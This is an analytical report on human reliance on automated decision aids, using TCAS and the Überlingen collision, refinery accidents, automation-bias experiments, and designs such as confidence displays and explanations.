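Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to count before and after. Analysts instead simulate large numbers of close encounters, with and without TCAS, and calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with TCAS / risk of collision without it

A ratio of 0% would mean that TCAS removed all the risk, and 100% that it made no difference. The ratio includes both the collisions that TCAS failed to prevent and those it caused by moving an aircraft out of a safe path. This is stricter than counting only the collisions prevented, and it avoids having to weight different kinds of error, because every event counted is a collision.

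EUROCONTROL gives a ratio of 4.9% for the current version, which is about a twentyfold reduction in risk. It describes this as a theoretical figure, based on models and covering only the system's logic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters from a model of American traffic and found a ratio of 1.59% when both aircraft followed their instructions, although it counted near-collisions. The difference shows how much the ratio depends on the simulated traffic and on what analysts count. In European radar data on real encounters, both crews received an instruction in only 172 of 1,084.

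An older European study cited in the guide estimated that fitting TCAS to a single aircraft cut that aircraft's collision risk by a factor of more than three, whatever equipment other aircraft carried. All these estimates show a large benefit from TCAS, but they depend on assumptions about how pilots respond. EUROCONTROL calls pilot response the most important single factor in how well the system performs.

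### How often crews follow the instruction

TCAS transmits its instructions to ground radar stations, so researchers can check what the aircraft did next. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The data contained 1,256 first instructions, about one for every 7,000 hours. Michalski and Drozdowski assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds.

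The stricter of two tests checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, to within 300 feet per minute. The other allowed for the pilot's five-second reaction time and the time an aircraft takes to change its vertical speed.

| Result | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the strict test | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct on the test with allowances | 55.0% | 53.7% |
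| Right direction but too weak, on the test with allowances | 31.4% | 28.4% |

At eight seconds, the strict test fails some crews who are responding correctly. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when its crew hears "descend", even a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assume needs about 9.6 seconds to pass. FlightGlobal's report on the study's first edition highlighted that 33% of crews had moved in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski later wrote that the strict test probably overcounted these crews. For climb and descend instructions, the test with allowances found that only about 5% had moved in the opposite direction.

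Still, on either test, crews flew at most 33% of climb and descend instructions correctly. Radar updates every four seconds and tracks vertical speed imperfectly, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. The study did not investigate its causes.

By a rough calculation, if crews follow 55% of instructions, about 48% of the collision risk remains, nearly ten times as much as with perfect compliance. This assumes that a followed instruction leaves 4.9% of the risk and an ignored one leaves all of it. The real figure is probably lower, because a weak response still adds some distance between the aircraft, and because the other crew may move too. But a crew that moves the wrong way can be worse off than one that does nothing. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews followed the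 instruction, but there were too few of the worst cases to draw statistically significant conclusions.

One proposal is to automate the response to TCAS instructions. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* examined this option because pilots often do not react as TCAS expects. Another is to build a system that depends less on perfect compliance. EUROCONTROL reports that a successor, ACAS Xa, improves on the safety of TCAS by 16% to 24% when pilots follow their instructions, and by about 47% when one pilot does not. In a simulation of 12 million flight hours, it also cut the number of instructions from 1,624 to 638.

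The radar data also revealed an error that crews could not make without the aid. TCAS has a mode that announces traffic but gives no instructions. Crews should normally use this mode only after certain failures. Over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) spent at least five minutes in it at altitude. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews selected it by mistake, although some of the equipment was probably faulty.

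### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were flying on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
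|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew starts descending; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Crew starts descending |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent; controller does not hear |
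| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. A co-pilot in the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, had pointed out twice that the TCAS command was "climb". The first time, the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The Tupolev crew erred by relying too little on TCAS, but they rejected its instruction in favour of one from a controller who was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart and appeared to have seen the danger. Their manuals were also unclear, as one passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when crews had no contact with controllers.

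The recorded heights also show that good advice can become dangerous when only one side follows it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it where they collided. The Boeing descended because its crew correctly obeyed TCAS. Either the controller's instruction or the computer's could have separated the aircraft on its own, but the combination led to the collision.

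BFU also found that the controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the direct telephone lines and a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not fully understand what the maintenance had switched off. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their screens and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich.

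According to *Überlingen*, a post on the company blog MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. Japan had already asked for this after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) described two problems that remained in the version of TCAS then in use. In one, seen at Überlingen, the software failed to reverse its instructions when one aircraft moved the wrong way. In the other, crews who heard "adjust vertical speed" often increased it when they should have reduced it. The report estimated that together these problems implied a risk of about one mid-air collision every three years in Europe. The next version improved the reversals and replaced the ambiguous words with "level off".

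### Why TCAS is weak evidence about AI advice

A collision-avoidance system uses a few measurements to choose from a short list of vertical manoeuvres, and engineers can test its rules on hundreds of thousands of simulated encounters. Refinery faults are too varied for engineers to simulate them all, so nobody can calculate a comparable risk ratio for a program that diagnoses them.

Pilots also have a different task from industrial operators. With only half a minute to respond, pilots are usually safer obeying a warning at once than judging the situation themselves, and their training and regulations require this. Operators can choose whether to follow advice about a leaking valve or a worn bearing, and requiring them to obey it would prevent them from rejecting bad advice. The twentyfold reduction therefore shows what a well-tested warning can achieve in a well-defined emergency, but it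 gives no basis for predicting the effect of broader advice.

The failures are more likely to carry over. Trained pilots with a mature system and clear rules still respond weakly or misread a phrase, so operators of a new AI aid will probably do no better without practice. Conflicts between sources of authority also occur elsewhere. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, volunteers abandoned sound advice because it seemed to contradict the written procedure.

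### What an aid would have faced at Milford Haven

Process plants have no equivalent of the TCAS record, but accident investigations show the kinds of problems a decision aid would have to handle. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff spent hours trying to stabilise it. Liquid kept flowing into a distillation column whose outlet valve was closed. It then passed through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. There it filled a drum and broke a pipe that was not built to carry liquid. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

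HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that the control system showed the valve as open. It also lists displays that gave no overview of the process, too many alarms, a modification nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. In the last eleven minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds.

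Colour-coding those alarms might have helped the operators find the urgent ones, as it seemed to in the formaldehyde-plant experiment, but it would not have corrected the valve's false signal. An aid would have had to detect that liquid was entering the column but not leaving it, and infer that the valve indicator was wrong. The conflict measure in the formaldehyde-plant software checks for this sort of contradiction. It works only if the developers have included the relevant readings and the instruments supplying them are sound, and HSE also found that instruments at the accident site had been inadequately maintained.

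The aid would then have needed to predict where the liquid would go next. The modification had reduced the plant's ability to empty the flare drum automatically, so a model built from the old drawings would have overestimated how quickly the drum could drain. Finally, the aid would have had to recommend a shutdown early enough to make a difference, and the operators, who were working hard to keep the unit running, might have refused. The investigation identifies the information they lacked, but it cannot establish what they would have done with it.

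### A field test on an oil platform's data

The automation company ABB has tried to address such problems with its Augmented Operator project, which began in 2020 with OKEA, the oil company that runs the Draugen platform off Norway. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues describe a set of tools that address five questions an operator might ask. All of them worked for ABB except one, who worked for OKEA, so the account comes from the supplier and its customer.

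| Question | How the software answers it | Test described |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything wrong? | Neural networks flag readings that differ from normal patterns | No detection or false-alarm rate |
| Why? | It traces links between equipment in plant diagrams and checks them against the data | No accuracy figure |
| What can be done? | It extracts common sequences from logs of operators' past actions | No test of the recommendations |
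| Will it work? | A neural network predicts the result of an action | Effects of changing a pump's speed, ten minutes ahead |
| Has it happened before? | It searches old readings and reports | Found similar pump trips and a likely cause |

The fourth tool addresses the slowness of conventional simulators of oil and chemical processes, which run only five to ten times faster than the real plant. If the process takes an hour to settle, an operator has to wait 6 to 12 minutes to see the result of one possible action, which is too long to compare several. A neural network trained on the plant's past behaviour can predict the result much faster. The Draugen test used specifications from the platform's operators and examined how changes to a water-injection pump would affect signals that can shut equipment down.

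Tan and colleagues say the software ran successfully, but they give no figure for how accurate its predictions were. They also say the tool gives operators certainty that their actions will work, which a prediction from past data cannot do. The third tool also relies on past data. Its logs record what operators did, which may not have been the best thing to do, so the software could recommend a common bad habit unless somebody checks the outcomes.

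In the article's closest example to an operator's decision, an operator had restarted a pump several times after it tripped. Users could find the cause, low suction pressure, by searching earlier trips and service reports. Better access to that history might well have prevented some of the restarts. But the researchers applied the tool to past events and did not compare operators who had it with operators who searched the records in the usual way.

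The project therefore shows that the software can work with data from a real platform, which is harder than working with clean simulated data. It provides no evidence about human error, because nobody counted wrong diagnoses, unnecessary restarts or missed faults with and without the aid. Even if pump trips fell after installation, crediting the software would require a comparison with similar pumps elsewhere, because a maintenance team could have repaired the suction problem in the meantime.

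### What incident databases leave out

There seems to be no published official investigation from 2025 or 2026 that attributes an industrial or aviation accident to an operator following AI advice. This is weak evidence that such advice is safe. Many of the tools are new, and investigations take time. BFU, the German air accident investigator, took almost two years to report on the Überlingen mid-air collision. Investigators may also have no record of what was on a screen, or no category for recording bad advice. Nobody knows how often operators have used AI advice, so the absence of reports does not put an upper limit on the error rate.

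Incident reports alone can't show whether operators rely too much or too little on an aid, because they don't record how often its advice was right or wrong overall. Suppose a database holds 40 cases in which operators followed wrong advice and 10 in which they rejected right advice. Over-reliance looks four times as common. If the aid gave wrong advice 100 times and right advice 10,000 times, operators followed 40% of the wrong advice and rejected 0.1% of the right advice, a 400-fold difference. If it instead gave wrong advice 10,000 times and right advice 100 times, they followed only 0.4% of the wrong advice and rejected 10% of the right advice, so under-reliance would be the greater problem.

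Successes are also missing from the records. An operator usually has nothing to report after catching a wrong diagnosis or avoiding a mistake because the aid was right. A database can therefore contain every accident that an aid contributed to and none that it prevented. The number of reports may also double because twice as many plants bought the software, or because a company started encouraging its staff to report.

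A EUROCONTROL review examined 90 European air traffic incidents in which aircraft came too close. Seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those (29%) a crew had failed to follow TCAS and only luck prevented a collision. That share cannot be compared with the radar study's finding that crews failed to fly about 45% of instructions correctly, because some crews in the seven incidents may never have received an instruction, and the radar study also counted weak responses as failures. The two figures therefore do not show that disobeying TCAS is less common in dangerous encounters than in ordinary ones, or that it is harmless.

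The review still led EUROCONTROL to make unfollowed TCAS instructions a safety priority, and reports of individual events had earlier helped to expose the ambiguous wording. Incident reports are useful for learning how an aid can fail, but measuring how often it fails requires a record of all the advice it gives, including when nothing goes wrong.

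## Why do operators follow wrong advice or ignore right advice?

In many experiments, people follow wrong advice without checking it because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. Too much trust is the usual explanation, but it fits only some of the evidence. In some experiments, people follow advice they rate poorly. Operators who ignore right advice often have sensible reasons too, such as a long run of false alarms.

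### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Suppose a decision aid monitors a storage tank, and a separate gauge on the same screen shows the level. Complacency means checking the gauge less often than the situation requires because the aid seems to be working. It can lead to both omission and commission errors. An operator who never looks at the gauge will miss a rising level if the aid gives no warning, and will shut off the feed if the aid wrongly reports an overfull tank.

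Automation bias, in which the aid's output takes the place of other evidence, can also affect operators who check the gauge. Some see a normal level and shut off the feed anyway because they assume the gauge is faulty. Others look at the gauge without taking in the reading. The plant's logs would record the same action in each case, but a reminder to check the gauge would help only operators who never looked.

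Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call automation bias weak when people don't consult available contradictory evidence, and strong when they have seen the evidence and still defer to the computer. They consider the weak form close to complacency. They also require that the operator could realistically have used the evidence, so they would not count someone who misses a reading under an impossible workload as biased.

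AeroSafety World (2010) gives an everyday example of complacency from a survey of pilots at a US airline. A controller assigns a different runway late in the flight, the pilots reprogram the flight computer, and they fail to notice that the descent mode has changed. They erred by not checking what the automation was doing, rather than by following wrong advice.

### The founding experiments

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a false engine fire in trials of this kind. The researchers first reminded the pilots of five signs of fire they could check besides the alert message. When the alerting system announced a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down.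 On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though other differences between the pilots could explain this. More experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

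Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist gave pilots an instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made a fuller comparison using students. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. Their main task was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map.

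Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

| Events | Average errors with the aid | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 5.0 (6%) | 16.2 (18%) |
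| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.9 (65%) | About 0, implied by the totals |
| All 100 | 11.3 | 16.3 |

The instruments that contradicted the aid were on the same screen as its messages, yet almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid still reduced the total number of errors, preventing about 11 per student on ordinary events and adding about six on events where it failed. Skitka and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of all 100 events together. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have increased total errors once it failed on more than about 20% of events.

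The 3% and 18% in the last column are not directly comparable. On the six unannounced events, the researchers counted an error only if a student did nothing, but on ordinary events pressing a wrong button also counted. The students had practised for only ten minutes, so the rates themselves should not be applied to trained operators.

In a follow-up, Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. One possible reason is that people put in less effort when they share a task, and the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

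### Attention, and when it is rational to stop checking

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias both arise largely from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks looks less at the one the aid is handling, and so knows less about that part of the plant. As long as the aid is right, this does no harm, and the operator has no reason to start checking again. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing the same work, add that automation bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action and when it does not show how confident it is in each case.

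The attention account explains omission errors well but commission errors less completely, because Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who follow wrong advice undervalue what they have seen or fail to take it in. Automation bias also occurs without competing tasks, such as when people only have to read an electrocardiogram (ECG).

Operators have little reason to check a very reliable aid. If it is right 99% of the time, an operator who checks 20 pieces of advice has an 82% chance of finding no errors. They may then check less and be less likely to catch the next failure.

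Accidents may not increase when operators catch a smaller share of an aid's errors, because the aid may also make fewer errors. Suppose a check reveals 80% of errors. If an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and the operator checks 80% of its advice, the operator catches 64% of its errors and misses 3.6 per 100 cases. If a better aid is wrong in 1% of cases and the operator checks only 20% of its advice, the operator catches 16% of its errors but misses only 0.84 per 100 cases. The plant is safer with the better aid, unless its safety case is still based on the operator catching most failures.

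Sometimes it is also reasonable not to check. Let *q* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *d* the probability that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice and *k* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile on average when:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*

If a check costs $50 of an operator's time, reveals 80% of errors and could prevent a loss of $5,000, it pays only when the aid is wrong more than 1.25% of the time. An operator could reasonably skip it with an aid that is right 99% of the time. If the possible loss is $1 million, the same check pays even when the aid is wrong only once in 16,000 cases. Counting skipped checks is therefore not enough to measure over-reliance, because some of them were not worth making.

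People check an aid less when it has been more reliable. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people accepted alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms were true. They also accepted silence more readily when it was a better sign that nothing was wrong. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people looked for threats in images while also tracking a target. Over time, their behaviour moved towards a strategy Schuler had calculated to be optimal. In further experiments, people accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so that they could give more attention to tracking.

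This explanation fits Skitka's results less well. Students with the aid were no better at tracking, their main task, than students without it, so the attention they took away from the gauges brought no measurable benefit there.

### What happens as automation increases

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage of a task, or if it also covered a later stage, for example by recommending an action as well as diagnosing the fault.

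The analysts ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
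| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in normal conditions and worse performance after a failure. Workload tended to fall, but this trend was weak and uncertain, and two experiments found a strong rise. The correlations show only the direction of these relationships, not how many extra errors to expect.

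In the second row, "failure" means that the aid broke down completely and people had to do the task themselves. This differs from wrong advice because an operator can see that an aid has stopped working. Where experiments tested wrong advice, the analysts treated commission errors as a sign of poor situation awareness. The last row therefore mixes what people knew with what they did, so it can't show that lower awareness caused the errors.

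The analysts also found a much stronger trade-off when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. In six experiments that made this change, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment gives more direct support, since wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong status displays did.

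Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing the 18 studies reasonable, but they still doubt that the studies can predict behaviour in real plants, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the experiments used students, which is another reason for caution. The trade-off is a good reason to test the effects of an aid's failures before installing it, but it does not reliably show how large those effects would be in a particular control room.

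### Is over-reliance just too much trust?

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". One possible explanation for both is that operators trust automation more or less than its performance warrants. If so, operators who know an aid's true accuracy should rely on it about the right amount.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that trust affects automation bias but does not fully explain it. In a study of dermatologists, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on the advice. Workload, expertise, first impressions and the effort needed to verify advice also affected how people used it. Eleven of the 35 studies were in health care and none were in process control,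 so the review is better evidence about possible causes than about their relative importance in a refinery.

People sometimes follow advice they do not rate highly. In one study, radiologists judged advice to be lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it anyway. In a survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider software that predicts reoffending particularly reliable, but still preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk.

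Trust also does not easily explain the behavior of Skitka's students. On average, they estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. However, students made more errors if they thought that the aid made their answers more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for watching the gauges.

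Expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not eliminate it. Romeo and Conti review a mammogram study of 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust plays a larger role, at least in the strong form of automation bias. One of their examples is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Inattention cannot easily explain those 38 errors, because the experts had already examined the tissue and formed a judgement.

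Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's ability warrants, however confident the person feels. This is their reply to the objection that an expert who is unsure may be right to defer to a good system. They give the example of a loan officer who is unsure but still wrong to defer. The officer tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy and knows that the software was trained on data with too few such applicants, but accepts its "high risk" label because the software has usually been right.

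The reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the software in that case. It works less well for the pathologists, because a wrong result does not prove that deferring was unreasonable. If they had kept their own judgement in all 67 cases, they would have done better in 38 and worse in 29, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that experts give up correct judgements, but not that they would do better if they deferred less often.

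Jovchevski and colleagues found clearer evidence in a game in which people used another player's record to decide whether to cooperate. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from AI encouraged it. Similar advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. This suggests that the AI label itself made people more likely to follow the advice, but they were playing for money with strangers, so the result may not apply to industrial operators.

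Work by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss, may reconcile these findings. When contradictory information was easy to see, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When they had to search for it, attention and effort mattered more. A control-room operator may therefore accept a diagnosis without trusting it much if checking it would mean opening three trend displays.

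### Why operators ignore right advice

False alarms are a common reason for under-reliance, and even an accurate detector can produce many of them when faults are rare. Let *b* be the share of checks in which a fault is present, *h* the probability of an alarm when there is a fault, and *f* the probability of an alarm when there is none. The share of alarms that are true is:

*hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

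Suppose a leak is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and the detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a leak. Then only about 9% of its alarms are true. An operator who assumes an alarm is false will be right about ten times out of eleven, but the one true alarm will look the same on the screen as the false ones.

Operators can check such alarms instead of ignoring them. Schuler found that people checked more often when an aid's record was worse. The effect seemed stronger for problems the aid had missed than for false alarms, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). False alarms are therefore most dangerous where checking is slow or impossible and the operator must either obey the alarm or dismiss it. Whether dismissal is reasonable depends on the stakes. A 9% chance of a real leak might not justify stopping production if the pipe carries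 water, but it probably would if the pipe carries chlorine.

Operators may also reject advice because it seems to conflict with a written procedure, as some participants did in the formaldehyde-plant study. They may do this even if they trust the software, because following the procedure is easier to defend if the result is bad. People face the opposite pressure when their organisation expects them to follow the software. Jovchevski and colleagues describe American doctors who risk a reputation for overprescribing if they depart from a drug-monitoring system's recommendations.

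Operators may also doubt advice that conflicts with what they already believe. Three studies in Romeo and Conti's review, including one of 124 police officers, found no general automation bias. People accepted recommendations that matched their own judgement and doubted those that did not. An aid used this way will prevent few errors, because operators reject its advice when it could have corrected them. Romeo and Conti object that these studies do not account for people who follow wrong advice despite their reluctance, like the radiologists who gave AI advice lower ratings. The same operator may show both patterns, relying on an aid for unfamiliar faults and dismissing it on familiar ones.

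Seeing software make a mistake can damage people's trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people may then override or avoid the software even when it is demonstrably better than human judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The timing of the mistake also matters. In a study reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. Experts were especially sensitive to the order.

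An operator can reasonably lose trust in an aid after an early mistake. Suppose a new aid is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). An operator who is right 80% of the time should prefer the aid at first, because its expected accuracy is 82.5%. If its first piece of advice is wrong, the probability that it is a good aid falls to 14% and its expected accuracy to about 74%, so the operator should now prefer their own judgement. If its next ten pieces of advice are right, its expected accuracy rises to about 90%, and the operator should rely on it again.

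An operator who has stopped reading the advice will not see those ten successes. Under-reliance can therefore hide the evidence that would correct it, whereas an obvious failure can correct over-reliance. After 100 correct recommendations, however, a single mistake should barely change the operator's estimate. Rejecting the aid then would be an overreaction, unless the mistake reveals a type of fault the aid cannot handle.

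People who know only a little about AI may be worse at judging when to follow its advice. In an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 people, also in the review, those with minimal knowledge of AI tended to reject its advice, and those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. People with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately.

### Loss of skill under long use

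Long use of an aid might weaken the skills operators need to catch its mistakes, as Bainbridge's ironies of automation imply. Jovchevski and colleagues say that loss of skill is extensively documented in aviation, medicine and other high-stakes work. They also warn that people who depend on an aid may miss the chance to develop advanced skills. Their paper is a philosophical analysis and measures neither effect.

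In the mammogram study, radiologists' accuracy fell because particular AI suggestions were wrong. Romeo and Conti link this result to a risk of deskilling, but the experiment did not test whether the radiologists' unaided ability had declined after long use of AI. The risk is a prediction based on how strongly the advice influenced them.

The poorer performance after automation breakdowns in the 2014 meta-analysis does not measure long-term skill decline either, because most participants were students who had only just learned the task and had no established skill to lose. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation may do badly because they do not know the current state of the plant. A few minutes with the trend displays could fix that, but would not help an operator who has forgotten how to diagnose a leak.

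To measure a decline in skill, researchers would have to test operators working without the aid before a plant installs it and again after a year or more. They would also need to test similar operators who had never used the aid, because skills can change for other reasons, such as less training or fewer faults to practise on. The tests should cover diagnosis as well as handling the controls, because an operator with an advisory aid still moves the valves but gets less practice at working out what is wrong. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison, so on their evidence the loss of diagnostic skill among industrial operators is a plausible prediction.

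If operators do lose diagnostic skill while using an aid, the loss could make the aid look better than it is. Suppose they misdiagnose 20% of faults before the plant introduces the aid and 10% with it. Three years later, the plant switches the aid off for a month and they misdiagnose 30%. Comparing that month with normal operation would suggest that the aid prevents two-thirds of errors, though it only halved the original rate.

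## Which designs, training and rules reduce over-reliance?

Displaying the aid's confidence in each piece of advice and letting operators see the aid fail during training have both reduced errors in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Neither remedy works against every kind of over-reliance. Getting an operator to check a tank gauge, for example, is a different problem from getting them to believe the gauge when it contradicts the aid.

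### Showing the aid's confidence

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time has the same reason to check every diagnosis. If the screen shows 98% confidence for one diagnosis and 60% for the next, the operator can focus on checking the second.

The best test of confidence displays is still the icing experiment in McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Pilots had fewer stalls when a display showed them the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that showing confidence levels reduced reliance on wrong advice, in a diabetes-management task. But that study tested people first without the display and then with it, so practice could explain part of the gain.

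A confidence display helps only if the aid's errors mostly occur when its confidence is low. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, 100 of them wrong, and an operator who checks a wrong diagnosis finds the error 80% of the time. An operator who checks half of the diagnoses at random catches 40 errors. If a new display marks 200 diagnoses as doubtful, the operator may check only those. If 80 of the 100 errors are among them, the operator catches 64 errors with 300 fewer checks. If only 30 are among them, the operator catches 24, fewer than without the display.

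Diagnostic models can assign a high probability to the wrong fault when the real fault is one the developers never modelled. Many of these models score how well each known fault fits the readings, then divide each score by the total so that the percentages add up to 100. Suppose three known faults score 0.002, 0.00005 and 0.00001, where a good fit would score close to 1. None of them fits, but the first still gets 0.002 / 0.00206, or 97%, so the operator sees a nearly certain diagnosis.

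Developers can reduce this problem by adding a "none of these" result, or by showing both how well the best diagnosis fits and how far ahead of the others it is. The conflict measure in the formaldehyde-plant software could be used for this. If the readings still conflict after the software has tried every fault it can diagnose, it should warn the operator that the fault may be new.

The main drawback is having to check the percentages' accuracy against many faults with known causes. The display also takes up attention. Slides from a conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, recommend prompting people only when their trust clearly needs correcting. McGuirl and Sarter's display was continuous, whereas an aid that interrupts only when necessary must first detect that the operator's trust is wrong.

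### Explaining the advice

Designers add explanations so that operators can judge advice without searching for all the evidence themselves. An explanation might be the readings behind a diagnosis, a highlighted area of a picture or a paragraph of reasons. This should help operators who skip checks because checking is slow.

A model can produce reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and its explanations look convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the advice is right only from 90% to 91%, which is too small an increase to justify an operator becoming much more willing to accept it.

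If the operator can compare the explanation with independent evidence, perhaps only 20% of the wrong answers will still look convincing. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the answer is right to nearly 98%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 53%, which is a good reason to check. Explanations help more when they look more different for right and wrong answers.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study outside industry, tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group without them, whether the AI gave only a label, wrote out its reasoning or highlighted passages. The online recruits were generally misled more often than the tutors, but the difference was not significant when the AI gave only written reasoning.

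In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed tasks that a software agent had carried out on a computer. Six said they accepted wrong results partly because the process looked reasonable or came with explanations. A step-by-step account can rest on a false reading even when every step the reviewer notices is sound.

Operators may be especially prone to over-reliance when they face hard faults. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a conversational aid for industrial tasks, cites earlier studies that link over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault is likely to want a long explanation but is less able to judge it.

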